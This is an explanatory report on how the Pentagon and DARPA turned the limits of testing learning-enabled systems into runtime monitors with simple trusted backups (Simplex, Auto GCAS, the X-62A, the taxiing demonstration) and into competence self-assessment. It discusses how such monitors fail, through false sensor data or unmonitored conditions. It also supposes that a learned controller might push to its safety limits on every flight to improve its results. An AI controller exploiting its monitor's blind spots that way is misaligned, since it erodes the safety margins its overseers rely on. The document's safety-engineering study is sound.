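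The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon's leaders, published a task force report on autonomy in July 2012. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, summarised its main recommendations. The task force recommended new developmental and operational testing techniques for the particular problems of autonomy. It also recommended that the services, when planning purchases, separate the software that makes decisions from the vehicle that carries it.

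The task force made its second recommendation because it found that purchasing programmes often treated autonomy software as an afterthought, since their milestones mostly concerned hardware. The Army researcher Stuart Young quoted this finding to a conference of testers. In *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, Young (2016) agreed that testers needed to see more of the software, and earlier, but warned that separating it from the vehicle might be hard. Both recommendations would improve the evidence available before fielding, but neither requires the system to check itself afterwards.

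### The step from testing to a monitor

*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) sets out the full argument for a runtime check. Matthew Clark, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, began the introduction as Dahm had, with the claim that existing methods require engineers to test every possible state of a system before fielding it, which is impossible for software that adapts. He argued that if engineers could prove that some mechanism keeps the system's behaviour within safe bounds while it runs, they might not need to verify everything inside those bounds. In his words, this would mean "shifting the analysis/test burden to the more provable run time assurance mechanism".

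Moving the burden to a provable mechanism helps only if that mechanism is much easier to verify than the system it guards. That is plausible when the bound is a minimum height or the edge of permitted airspace, because the surveillance drone's flight software could be thousands of times more complicated than a program that compares its position with a line on a map. It is less plausible when the mechanism has to recognise that a vision model has mistaken a lorry for a shed.

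Clark listed several problems in flight that engineers had identified as solvable only at run time:

- unexpected interactions with other vehicles or with anything else outside the aircraft
- decisions about the mission or battle that affect the safety of the flight
- modes of the system that nobody had tested
- control decisions that the aircraft makes for itself

Some testing problems go beyond a shortage of trials. If two aircraft from different makers meet in a way that neither maker foresaw, more flights by either maker might not have produced the encounter. A check during the encounter at least has access to facts such as the distance between the aircraft and how fast they are closing.

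Clark also compared the monitor to a human safety driver. By then, Google's experimental car had driven more than 100,000 miles in California, where the law required a person in the car who could take over. Clark wrote that engineers would need a certified algorithm that could guarantee the car's safety in busy streets before they could do without that person. In this view, the monitor replaces a human supervisor as well as making up for missing tests, and the need for it grows as vehicles operate without people on board.

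Clark acknowledged that a boundary accounting for every possible environment takes a great deal of computing to work out in advance, and even more effort to keep up to date during a flight. Engineers can draw the boundary only by making assumptions about the environment, and it covers only the kinds of failure they know about. It must also leave the adaptive controller enough room to be useful. The study set out to identify the research needed, because no common framework for autonomous vehicles yet existed.

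Runtime assurance predated the worry about learning systems. Clark traced it to work by the engineering firm Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, and wrote that it had been recognised as a key technology as early as 2002. Its purpose then was to let aircraft use advanced and complex flight controls. He compared it to the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also switched from an advanced controller to a simpler one before the system crossed a boundary. The difficulty of testing learning systems later gave runtime assurance a much larger role.

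Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes a three-year programme that did some of that job, funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory and managed by Clark. The advanced controller could remain uncertified, but the monitor and the backup controller had to be certified. The engineers treated the whole protected arrangement as a certified system. They had in mind groups of unmanned aircraft that would split up to watch several towns and then meet again.

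*Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, an official web page from the Defense Innovation Marketplace, presents both the Air Force's complaint and this design. It proposes a monitor with a simpler backup controller, which engineers could verify by traditional methods because it has a finite number of states. The page lists no date, author or references. A later paragraph repeats Dahm's 2010 letter to the Air Force's leaders almost word for word, so whoever compiled the page probably drew on *Technology Horizons* for its description of the problem. The solution matches Simplex and the work of Barron and Lockheed, though the page doesn't credit them.

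The page was later used to justify runtime checks, but its support for them is tentative. It lists runtime monitoring as one of two approaches that "may prove to be viable alternatives", and the other is "quantum" verification, which it does not explain. According to the page, hidden assumptions in a developer's general approach are also likely to cause more trouble than gaps in the stated test coverage. If so, a monitor built by the same developer on the same assumptions could share the fault. If the drone's developers had forgotten about snow, a limit on its height would still work, but a monitor trained to recognise bad photographs might not.

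### The 2015 strategy

In May 2015 the Pentagon's research and engineering office published a strategy for investing in ways to test autonomy. It came from a working group with members from across the services and defence agencies. Clark, who had made the case for runtime assurance in 2013, helped to lead the group and so could help set research priorities for the whole department.

The strategy listed the lack of verification during deployment as a gap for research to fill. It also made the broadest complaint about testing, in a passage DARPA later quoted that described "testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs" as standard practice and called it unachievable. No service had ever tested a complex aircraft that way. The strategy would have been more accurate, though less dramatic, if it had argued that learning systems weaken the reasoning testers use to predict how a system will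 behave in untested conditions. It did recognise that existing methods were insufficient "by themselves", which leaves them a large role.

The group set five goals. The table places them beside the activities that Young listed in March 2016, ten months after publication.

| Goal | What the group wanted | Activities listed in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Precise standards that let software check whether requirements are testable and consistent | A proposal for a small starter project |
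| 2. Design | Traceable evidence for the system's decisions at every level of the design | A university research project, submitted through the Navy, on mathematical verification |
| 3. Testing | Results from simulation and trials that later teams can reuse | Advice on changing test methods, and a study of test facilities |
| 4. Runtime prediction and recovery | Monitoring in real time that predicts undesired decisions and limits their effects | None listed under this goal |
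| 5. Assurance arguments | Reusable assurance cases built from earlier evidence | A study of licensing |

Only the fourth goal clearly calls for a check during operation. The others concern evidence that engineers gather beforehand or how they organise it. In his 2015 briefing, Bornstein placed assurance from "run time constrained behavior" among the long-term trends, well behind coordinating existing work. The strategy therefore officially adopted runtime checks, but not as its main solution.

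Work on the fourth goal was already under way, although its entry in the table is blank. The Air Force Research Laboratory had funded Barron's programme, and the university project covered both design and operation. According to its description, researchers were to analyse the system in advance for some conditions, then verify and bound its behaviour in real time when it met unexpected ones. That combination closely resembles the programme DARPA announced the following year.

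The same premise could also lead to licensing. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues started from the view that comprehensive testing was impractical, particularly for systems whose response to the same input can change over time. The Pentagon had asked them to consider whether such a system could earn a licence through accumulated evidence, much as a person does. Young described a task-by-task scheme in which examiners would document a learning algorithm's training and record as they would an operator's competence. Under this scheme, the drone might be licensed to patrol open roads in summer long before anyone trusted it in a snowy town.

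This kind of licence requires someone to judge competence, but that need not be the machine. Young reported, without giving a reason, that the office planned no further studies of licensing after this one, so the idea lost ground for the time being.

### How much money went to test methods

The Pentagon's 2015 budget suggests how seriously it took its own warnings. Young calculated that only 6 to 9 per cent of that year's spending on autonomy research and development went to new methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Bornstein put the year's total for autonomy research at $149 million, so test methods would have received roughly $9 million to $13 million. Most of the rest went to better perception and reasoning, cooperation between people and machines, and machines that work in teams.

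Dahm had called the lack of verification methods the greatest barrier to using autonomy, yet five years later the Pentagon was spending at least ten times as much on other autonomy research as on verification. Research on runtime checks could have received only part of the verification money, because the strategy had four other goals.

The comparison is imperfect because research on verification consists largely of mathematics and software, so it may cost less than building robots and running them in the field. The percentage covers research into new test methods, not the cost of testing actual weapons. It also describes the budget just before the strategy appeared, and Young showed it partly to argue that the share should rise. It is good evidence that the warnings had not yet shifted much funding by 2015, but it doesn't cover later years.

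### Assured Autonomy and its reasons

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays universities and companies for ambitious research that the services might later use. In August 2017 its programme manager Sandeep Neema presented a new programme to potential bidders. His briefing, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), is separate from Kuhn's presentation of the same title on combinatorial testing. Neema's briefing opened with the limits of testing, which makes it the most direct evidence that those limits led to research on runtime checks.

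His first slide after the title gave three reasons why assurance for autonomous systems is hard. He quoted the strategy's statement that full testing was becoming infeasible. He cited RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles of driving, at a cost of $6 billion. He also quoted the Defense Science Board's second study of autonomy, from June 2016. It held that the Pentagon's decision to deploy such systems must rest on trust that they would work well in their intended use and that using them would not lead to consequences their owners would deeply regret.

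The RAND figure is a weaker reason than it looks, because few military programmes need to prove a modest improvement on human drivers' death rate. The strategy's passage is closer to the Pentagon's problem, although its account of normal testing is exaggerated.

Neema used a car's brakes as an example. Engineers can assure the safety of an electronic system that applies the brakes when a driver presses the pedal, because the usual methods of proof, simulation and testing produce evidence that remains valid. They can't do so in the same way once a neural network decides from camera images when to brake and another learned component adapts the controls. He wrote that learning introduces uncertainty into the system's design and unpredictable behaviour into its operation.

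He asked for research in four areas:

- tools for designing and verifying learning systems before use
- monitors that enforce safety limits and detect distribution shift, together with safer methods of learning
- assurance cases that software can re-evaluate during operation
- vehicles or other platforms on which to try the results

The first area aims to improve the evidence that engineers gather in advance, including through wider test coverage and simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour. Much of the second area and all of the third consist of runtime checks. Neema was therefore asking for both better verification and runtime checks, and he expected each to supply what the other needed.

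"Conditional evidence" linked them. The briefing uses the phrase as a label in its diagrams without defining it, but the arrangement makes the meaning fairly clear. Proofs, simulations and tests of a learning system produce evidence that supports the assurance case only while certain assumptions hold, so the teams producing it would tell the monitoring teams which conditions to watch.

Suppose the drone's developers have good evidence that its vision model finds lorries reliably in light haze with a clean lens. Their assurance case uses this evidence to support the claim that the drone can report whether a road is clear. During a patrol, one monitor estimates the haze and another looks for dirt on the lens. If the haze thickens, the evidence about light haze no longer applies and the claim loses its support. The evidence that the drone can find its way home does not depend on haze, so it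 still applies and the drone can return to base.

This is an improvement on an ordinary test report. The results in such a report also hold only under certain conditions, but the people relying on them have to remember those conditions and notice when they no longer apply, for example because the weather has changed. Neema wanted the system itself to keep track of the conditions and detect when they no longer applied.

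The overall risk still depends on the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that the vision model fails on one patrol in 1,000 when the haze is light. Thick haze occurs on 5 per cent of patrols, the monitor misses it one time in ten, and the model then fails half the time. The missed haze would cause failures on 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 of all patrols, or one in 400. That is more than twice as many failures as would occur in light haze, and more evidence about light haze would not reveal them.

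Neema put the existing requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials and set targets for reducing it over three phases, planned to take four years in total.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials, as a multiple of the existing number | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Number of trials this implies | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Learning components in the system | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
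| Items of conditional evidence | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of the system's computing resources used by monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Bidders were supposed to cut the number of trials by a factor of 1,000 while the systems became more complicated. Neema called the figures illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own measures, so the targets are better read as ambitions than as contractual requirements. The briefing does not give the source of the starting figure or the failure rate it was meant to establish.

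If a system completes 100,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about three in 100,000. After 100 trials without a failure, they can be that confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent, and after ten, below about 26 per cent. To support the lowest of these rates with so few trials, the programme's engineers would have to get nearly all their evidence from proofs, simulations and monitors. If any of those rested on a false assumption, ten trials would be unlikely to expose it.

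Neema's example was an unmanned ship that would first learn to recognise other vessels and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and later learn to trail a vessel trying to get away. The teams would start in simulation and finish with a physical stand-in for the ship. The collision rules suit the method well because they already describe correct behaviour in writing. Trailing an evasive vessel is a harder fit, since a captain who knows which conditions the monitors check can look for ones they don't.

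In his briefing to bidders, Neema cited the testing strategy by name, listed fewer trials as an objective, and asked how bidders' work would reduce the need for statistical testing. This links the programme to the strategy about as clearly as public documents usually do. But programme managers also use such briefings to persuade, choosing quotations that make a problem look urgent, and DARPA may have had reasons that Neema left off his slides.

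### Competence and the other meaning of trust

In January 2019 DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop learning systems that assess their own ability at a task and report it to the people working with them. DARPA presented the programme mainly as a way to build trust between people and machines.

Trust had also appeared in the testing documents, but with a different meaning. Dahm wrote of "certifiable trust", which the Air Force would grant to a system after verifying it. A soldier who works beside a machine has to know when to rely on it and when to do the job herself, and the answer may change several times in a day. For example, rain may become too heavy for a drone's camera, and a certificate issued two years earlier wouldn't show whether that had happened.

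The Pentagon's researchers had already separated these problems in 2015, when Bornstein divided autonomy research into four fields. One field was testing, and another covered how people and machines work together, including trust between them. Researchers in that second field aimed, among other things, to help people understand what a machine is doing and why. One of the field's hard problems was that the relative competence of people and machines keeps changing, so each must be able to hand work to the other smoothly. DARPA's stated reason for the 2019 programme fits that field much better than it fits the strategy's fourth goal.

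The fields overlapped. In the monitoring part of Assured Autonomy, Neema asked for ways to judge how well learned components perform as conditions move away from those in training. This is close to competence self-assessment, and the motive was assurance. The Defense Innovation Marketplace page also stated that testing would have to establish both a system's safety and its competence at its tasks. People who worried about testing evidently saw that a safe system could still perform its tasks badly. Measuring competence through testing is different, however, from having a machine estimate its own.

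Full testing before fielding would reduce the need for checks during operation but not eliminate it. If engineers could fully verify the drone's advanced flight controller, they would have much less reason to add a monitor and a backup, although they might keep them in case equipment broke. A commander would still want to know how likely the drone was to find vehicles on a particular road in the current light. Complete test results would make that easier to estimate, but a person or a system would still have to match them to the current conditions.

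The limits of testing therefore pushed the Pentagon to expand and fund runtime assurance, an idea engineers already had. Clark explicitly argued for runtime assurance on these grounds, the 2015 strategy made it one of five goals, and DARPA cited the strategy when it asked for bids. The limits of testing had a weaker influence on competence self-assessment. They made such estimates more attractive and brought related work into Assured Autonomy, but the reason DARPA gave most prominently in 2019 was that people need to know when to rely on a machine.

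## Runtime assurance: a trusted backup for an untrusted component

The Pentagon paid to develop two kinds of check, runtime assurance and competence self-assessment. Runtime assurance is older and has a longer record in service. It pairs an untrusted controller, which does the useful work, with a simple, trusted backup.

Until now the surveillance drone's only learned part has been its vision model. Suppose its developers add a learned controller that steers the aircraft to get clearer views of the road. It may fly better than hand-written software, but nobody can prove that it will never leave the permitted airspace. With runtime assurance, the drone would repeat these steps many times a second:

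1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a speed and a direction.
2. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed and works out whether the backup could still keep it inside the boundary if the command went ahead.
3. If the backup could, a switch passes the command to the motors.
4. If it could not, the switch passes on the backup's command instead, which is to brake and hover.
5. Once the drone is well clear of the boundary, the monitor returns control to the learned controller or waits for an operator to do so.

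This is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues. The monitor needs no information about how the learned controller chose its command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory and university engineers, therefore argues that proving the system safe gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complicated.

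### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary, because the drone can't stop on the spot. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no limit because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

Engineers therefore define a "safe set", which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. A state includes the system's position, speed and anything else needed to predict its motion. The speeding car is outside the safe set well before it touches the wall, while it is still within its limits.

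The monitor can leave the learned controller in charge only if the system will still be in the safe set when the backup takes effect, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime. Let *S* be the safe set, *x* the current state and *T* the longest time the system could need to detect the danger and react. If *R*(*x*, *T*) contains every state the system could reach within that time, the condition for leaving the learned controller in charge is:

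*R*(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *S*

If even one reachable state lies outside *S*, the monitor must switch.

For a drone flying straight at a boundary, this becomes a calculation of stopping distance. Suppose it is flying at speed *v*, the backup can slow it at a rate *b*, and the learned controller could accelerate it towards the boundary at a rate *a* until the backup takes over. If the position reading could be wrong by a distance *e*, the learned controller can stay in charge while the measured distance *d* satisfies:

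*d* > *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b* + *e*

The first two terms give the distance covered before braking begins. The third is the braking distance from the higher speed the drone may have reached by then, and the last allows for the error in position.

A hypothetical drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2. Its position reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres, and all delays, including the wait between checks, total at most half a second.

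| Speed towards the boundary | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 12.5 metres | 25.4 metres |
| 20 metres per second | 50 metres | 70.4 metres |
| 30 metres per second | 112.5 metres | 140.4 metres |

With the drone flying at 20 metres per second, a monitor based only on braking distance would switch to the backup 50 metres from the boundary. If the learned controller accelerated during the half-second delay, the drone would cross the boundary at about 11 metres per second and stop 15 metres beyond it.

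The answer is reliable only if the figures used to calculate it are accurate. If a tailwind cut the braking rate from 4 to 3, a drone that switched at 70.4 metres would overrun the boundary by about 13 metres, even with a perfect position reading. But none of the figures depends on what the controller has learned. The limit on acceleration, for example, comes from the motors, so it stays the same when developers retrain the controller.

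A fighter banking over mountains has too many variables for such a short formula. Its monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, checking that the predicted path breaks no limit and ends somewhere safe. This method works well in changing surroundings, but longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the aircraft model. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so engineers have to place them close together or add a margin.

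### Giving control back

If the monitor returned control as soon as the drone was back in the safe set, the learned controller might turn straight back towards the boundary. Control could then pass back and forth several times a second, which engineers call chattering. Chattering can wear out the motors and interrupt other equipment on board.

Designers usually solve this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. The drone's backup might stay in control until the aircraft is 100 metres from the boundary and moving away from it. For a more serious alarm, the designers might require an operator to find out what went wrong before control is returned.

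### Correcting commands without a switch

A sudden takeover can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Some designs therefore adjust commands continuously, and many of them calculate the safe command closest to the one requested. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a method that needs less computing. It blends the requested command with the backup's:

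command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and β determines how early the correction starts. When no margin is left, λ equals 1 and the backup has full control. The backup's share of control falls to 37 per cent when β*h* is 1 and to less than 1 per cent when β*h* is 5.

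Singletary and colleagues tested the method in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They used the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for testing experimental flight controls. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on its height and position and on the g-force on the crew. The backup manoeuvre for these flights was a level 180-degree turn.

The aircraft completed all 14 test scenarios over five flights and stayed within its height and position limits. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modeled. Their model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out the wind. The aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against the minimum height. A stronger correction would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

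Those overshoots were small, and the engineers could have prevented them by setting the limit a little lower. But the overshoots show that a proof about a model holds for the real aircraft only as far as the aircraft behaves like the model.

### What engineers still have to verify

ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, in October 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to develop every trusted part to a level of rigour that depends on how dangerous a failure would be. NASA's involvement grew out of its work with the Federal Aviation Administration on collision avoidance, according to Skoog in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*.

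For the drone's airspace limit, the work would divide as follows.

| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Sensors and input checks | Errors in position and speed stay within the stated margin, and the system detects failed or inconsistent readings |
| Monitor | It applies the switching condition correctly and seldom raises a false alarm |
| Switch | Exactly one controller commands the motors at any time, and the change causes no dangerous jolt |
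| Backup | It can stop the drone from every state in which the monitor might call on it |
| Timing | Detection and reaction never take longer than the time allowed in the switching condition |
| Learned controller | Nothing about how it chooses commands, for this limit only |

The last row holds only if the learned controller can't interfere with the trusted parts, for example by using up computing time the monitor needs. ASTM recommends keeping the parts separate for reasons like this.

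The standard also allows designers to rely on the arrangement only in conditions that both the monitor and the backup can handle. If the drone's monitor works in any wind but its backup can stop the aircraft only in winds below 30 knots, the designers have to make sure that nobody flies the drone in stronger winds.

Under those conditions, the developers could issue a new learned controller every month without repeating the proof that the drone stays in its airspace. They would avoid the problem of outdated test evidence, but only for that one limit.

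Engineers would still need to test whether the new controller does its job. ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller, and Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller's safety. A drone that headed for the boundary every few minutes would spend little time watching the road, and the backup could fail each time it had to take over.

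### The taxiing demonstration

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme demonstrated runtime assurance on an aircraft that steered itself along runways and taxiways. The steering relied on a learned component, a neural network that used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi system, and a team led by Collins Aerospace added the runtime assurance.

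Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimated the same distance without the neural network:

- The preferred monitor calculated it from satellite navigation.
- A second monitor used conventional image processing to find the painted line.
- A third used measurements of the aircraft's acceleration, starting from the last good estimate by one of the others.

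The software used whichever estimate had the smallest expected error. It told the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The engineers used a formal specification to generate the software that chose which monitor and command to use, with a proof that the software matched the specification.

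To create a defect, the engineers trained the neural network only on images from the morning and ran it at four in the afternoon. In another test, they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft within its limits.

These runs show that the arrangement can work against distribution shift. The monitors measured the aircraft's position directly, so they didn't need to recognise afternoon light or know anything about the training images. But Cofer gives no number of runs and no miss rate, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how dependable the arrangement would be over thousands of journeys. The neural network's output was also unusually easy to check, because satellite navigation and a painted line gave the engineers independent ways to do it. Cofer asked whether monitors and backups can always be easier to verify than the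 learned component.

### The F-16's record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 has the best record in service. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

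The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over when the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a clear course.

The developers worried about false alarms as well as missed ones. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that a takeover would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could recover.

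The requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, were to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one said that a single false takeover would probably lead them to do so. The system is also inactive during landing and aerial refuelling.

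Developmental testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter units. If the pull-ups had been independent trials, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 560 fails. The statistical evidence is weaker than that because many flights included several pull-ups. The engineers could also rely on well-understood physics to predict how an F-16 pulls out of a dive.

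DefenceTalk, a military news site, reports that 34 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground while under control between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014. By July 2020 the system had saved ten aircraft and eleven pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. An AFRL specialist said it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carried it. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026.

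The list of successful rescues is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can prevent real crashes. It doesn't establish a miss rate, because it leaves out the times the system should have acted and did not.

No learned component flew these aircraft, either. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that the human pilot is the component it guards against. The switching condition would be the same for a neural network, but the demands on the backup might differ. Pilots rarely fly toward the ground deliberately, but a learned controller might fly right up to a limit on every flight if doing so improved its results.

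### AI-flown tests on the X-62A

Learned software has flown the X-62A, a full-sized fighter. The Air Force and DARPA installed the AI in late 2022, and the work led to a dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, they did not change the existing system of "safety trips" proven in the late 1990s.

The safety trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the trips protected the aircraft "very, very well". He also said every one of these test flights was considered low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

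The testers could therefore fly AI software that nobody had proved safe, but the final fallback was a pilot in the cockpit who could judge the situation and land the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft would need software to make those judgments and land.

More recent flights have given the AI harder tasks, such as evading missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes AI that learned to do this through billions of simulated missions. The project also tested algorithms that compare the AI's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. A mismatch could warn testers that the simulations no longer predicted its behaviour well, but the comparison alone does not keep the aircraft within a limit.

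In April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The Test Pilot School ran a second set of tests that month, which included improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), does not report how often those rules intervened or whether they ever failed to. The 27 intercepts are evidence of what the AI can do, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the safety rules are.

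### Where the protection ends

Runtime assurance needs a safe state to fall back to. A ground vehicle or a hovering drone can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. An interceptor missile seconds from its target can do none of these things. It could perhaps destroy itself, but that would let the incoming weapon through.

A fallback that protects one safety limit may break another. Stopping a taxiing aircraft keeps it off the grass but may leave it in the path of a landing plane. In Skoog's NASA project, engineers flew a small aircraft with separate monitors for the ground, a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. The monitors' commands could conflict, so the software gave priority to the monitor guarding against the worst consequence. For an uncrewed aircraft, avoiding a mid-air collision that might kill people took priority over avoiding a crash that would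 destroy only property. Someone has to set this ranking before the flight, and it will not always suit the circumstances.

Other people's behaviour can undermine the calculation too. Clark and colleagues gave an example in which two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. They calculated which positions were safe by assuming that one aircraft would hold its speed and heading while the other turned. An enemy pilot would not fly so predictably. Engineers could allow for the most dangerous manoeuvre the enemy could make, but the set of safe positions would shrink, perhaps until the backup was in control for most of the flight.

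A correct switching rule can still fail if the measurements it needs are missing or wrong. By 2017 AFRL had flight-tested a version of the F-16 system that also avoids other aircraft. The laboratory later reported that the software was ready but that the services could not field it because they lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange their positions. Auto GCAS itself relies on satellite navigation and a terrain map. If an enemy fed the drone false satellite signals, its monitor could apply the switching condition correctly to the wrong position and let the aircraft cross the boundary.

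Engineers also can't write a switching condition for mistakes such as reporting a shed as a lorry, because they can't measure such mistakes the way they measure distance to a boundary. To catch them the way the taxiing monitors caught errors, the drone would need a second, trustworthy way to identify vehicles. If the developers had one, they would have much less need for the learned vision model.

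## Competence self-assessment: estimating the chance of success

Runtime assurance can keep the drone inside its airspace, but the commander who sent it also wants to know whether its report on the road will be any good. Competence self-assessment tries to answer with a probability:

P(outcome | system, task, present conditions)

The vertical bar means "given". For the drone, the outcome might be finding at least 90% of the vehicles on a certain road. The system is this aircraft with its current vision model, and the conditions are this afternoon's light haze and a clean lens. A change in any of these can change the estimate, so the drone needs a new estimate if its vision model is retrained or if it rains.

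People have to decide what counts as success, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues call the competency standard in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2025). The drone might have a 90 per cent chance of finding half the vehicles but only a 40 per cent chance of finding nine in ten, so "90 per cent confident" means little until someone states the standard.

Vision models already produce confidence figures, but each figure applies to a single label, such as "lorry". Even if the drone really has a 95 per cent chance of recognising each lorry in a convoy of twelve, it has only a 54 per cent chance of recognising them all, assuming its errors are independent. The model also produces no figure for a lorry it has overlooked.

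The simpler runtime checks, such as a detector of unfamiliar images or an airspace monitor, don't estimate the chance of success at all.

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme paid for much of the work on such estimates. DARPA (2019) presented this work as a step towards making machines trusted partners. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA wanted contractors to measure four things: coverage (whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence), correctness (whether it gets each influence right), fidelity (whether it predicts the level of competence accurately) and reliability (whether the system then performs at the stated level).

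### Simulating the task in advance

One way to estimate the chance of success is to simulate the task many times from the current starting point, using the system's own controller, and count the successes. If 83 of 100 simulated runs succeed, the estimate is 83 per cent.

This requires a "world model", software that predicts what will happen after each action. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a neural network to do this, with DARPA funding. It predicted a range of possible next states and retained information about earlier ones. It received one real observation at the start of each task and predicted everything after that.

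They tested it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. In some versions they added random noise to the controls or secretly weakened the arm. They made 1,000 forecasts for each task and compared them with what happened, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability of success, and *o* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

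| Simulated task | Network with memory and a range of predictions | Network with a range of predictions but no memory | Network with memory but a single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

The network that made a single prediction could only put the chance of success at 0 or 100 per cent. On the pole task, its estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent, so a detailed world model can still give bad estimates if it ignores randomness.

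Acharya and colleagues designed even the best network to represent only randomness in the task, such as noisy controls, and not errors in what it had learned. If the world model is wrong about snow, a thousand simulated patrols will all repeat the mistake.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A low estimate doesn't tell a supervisor what is wrong. The task may be hard, the plan may be poor, or the system may have misunderstood its orders. Israelsen and colleagues therefore divide the assessment into five factors, in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence:

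- outcome assessment: how good the results are likely to be if the system follows its plan
- solver quality: how the plan compares with one from a better planner
- model quality: how well the system's model of the world matches what it observes
- alignment quality: how faithfully the system has turned the user's wishes into goals
- past experience: how this task and similar ones have gone before

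They give working calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality. The other factors are harder to compute. Alignment quality is especially hard because engineers have no settled way to measure whether a mathematical goal includes everything the user cares about.

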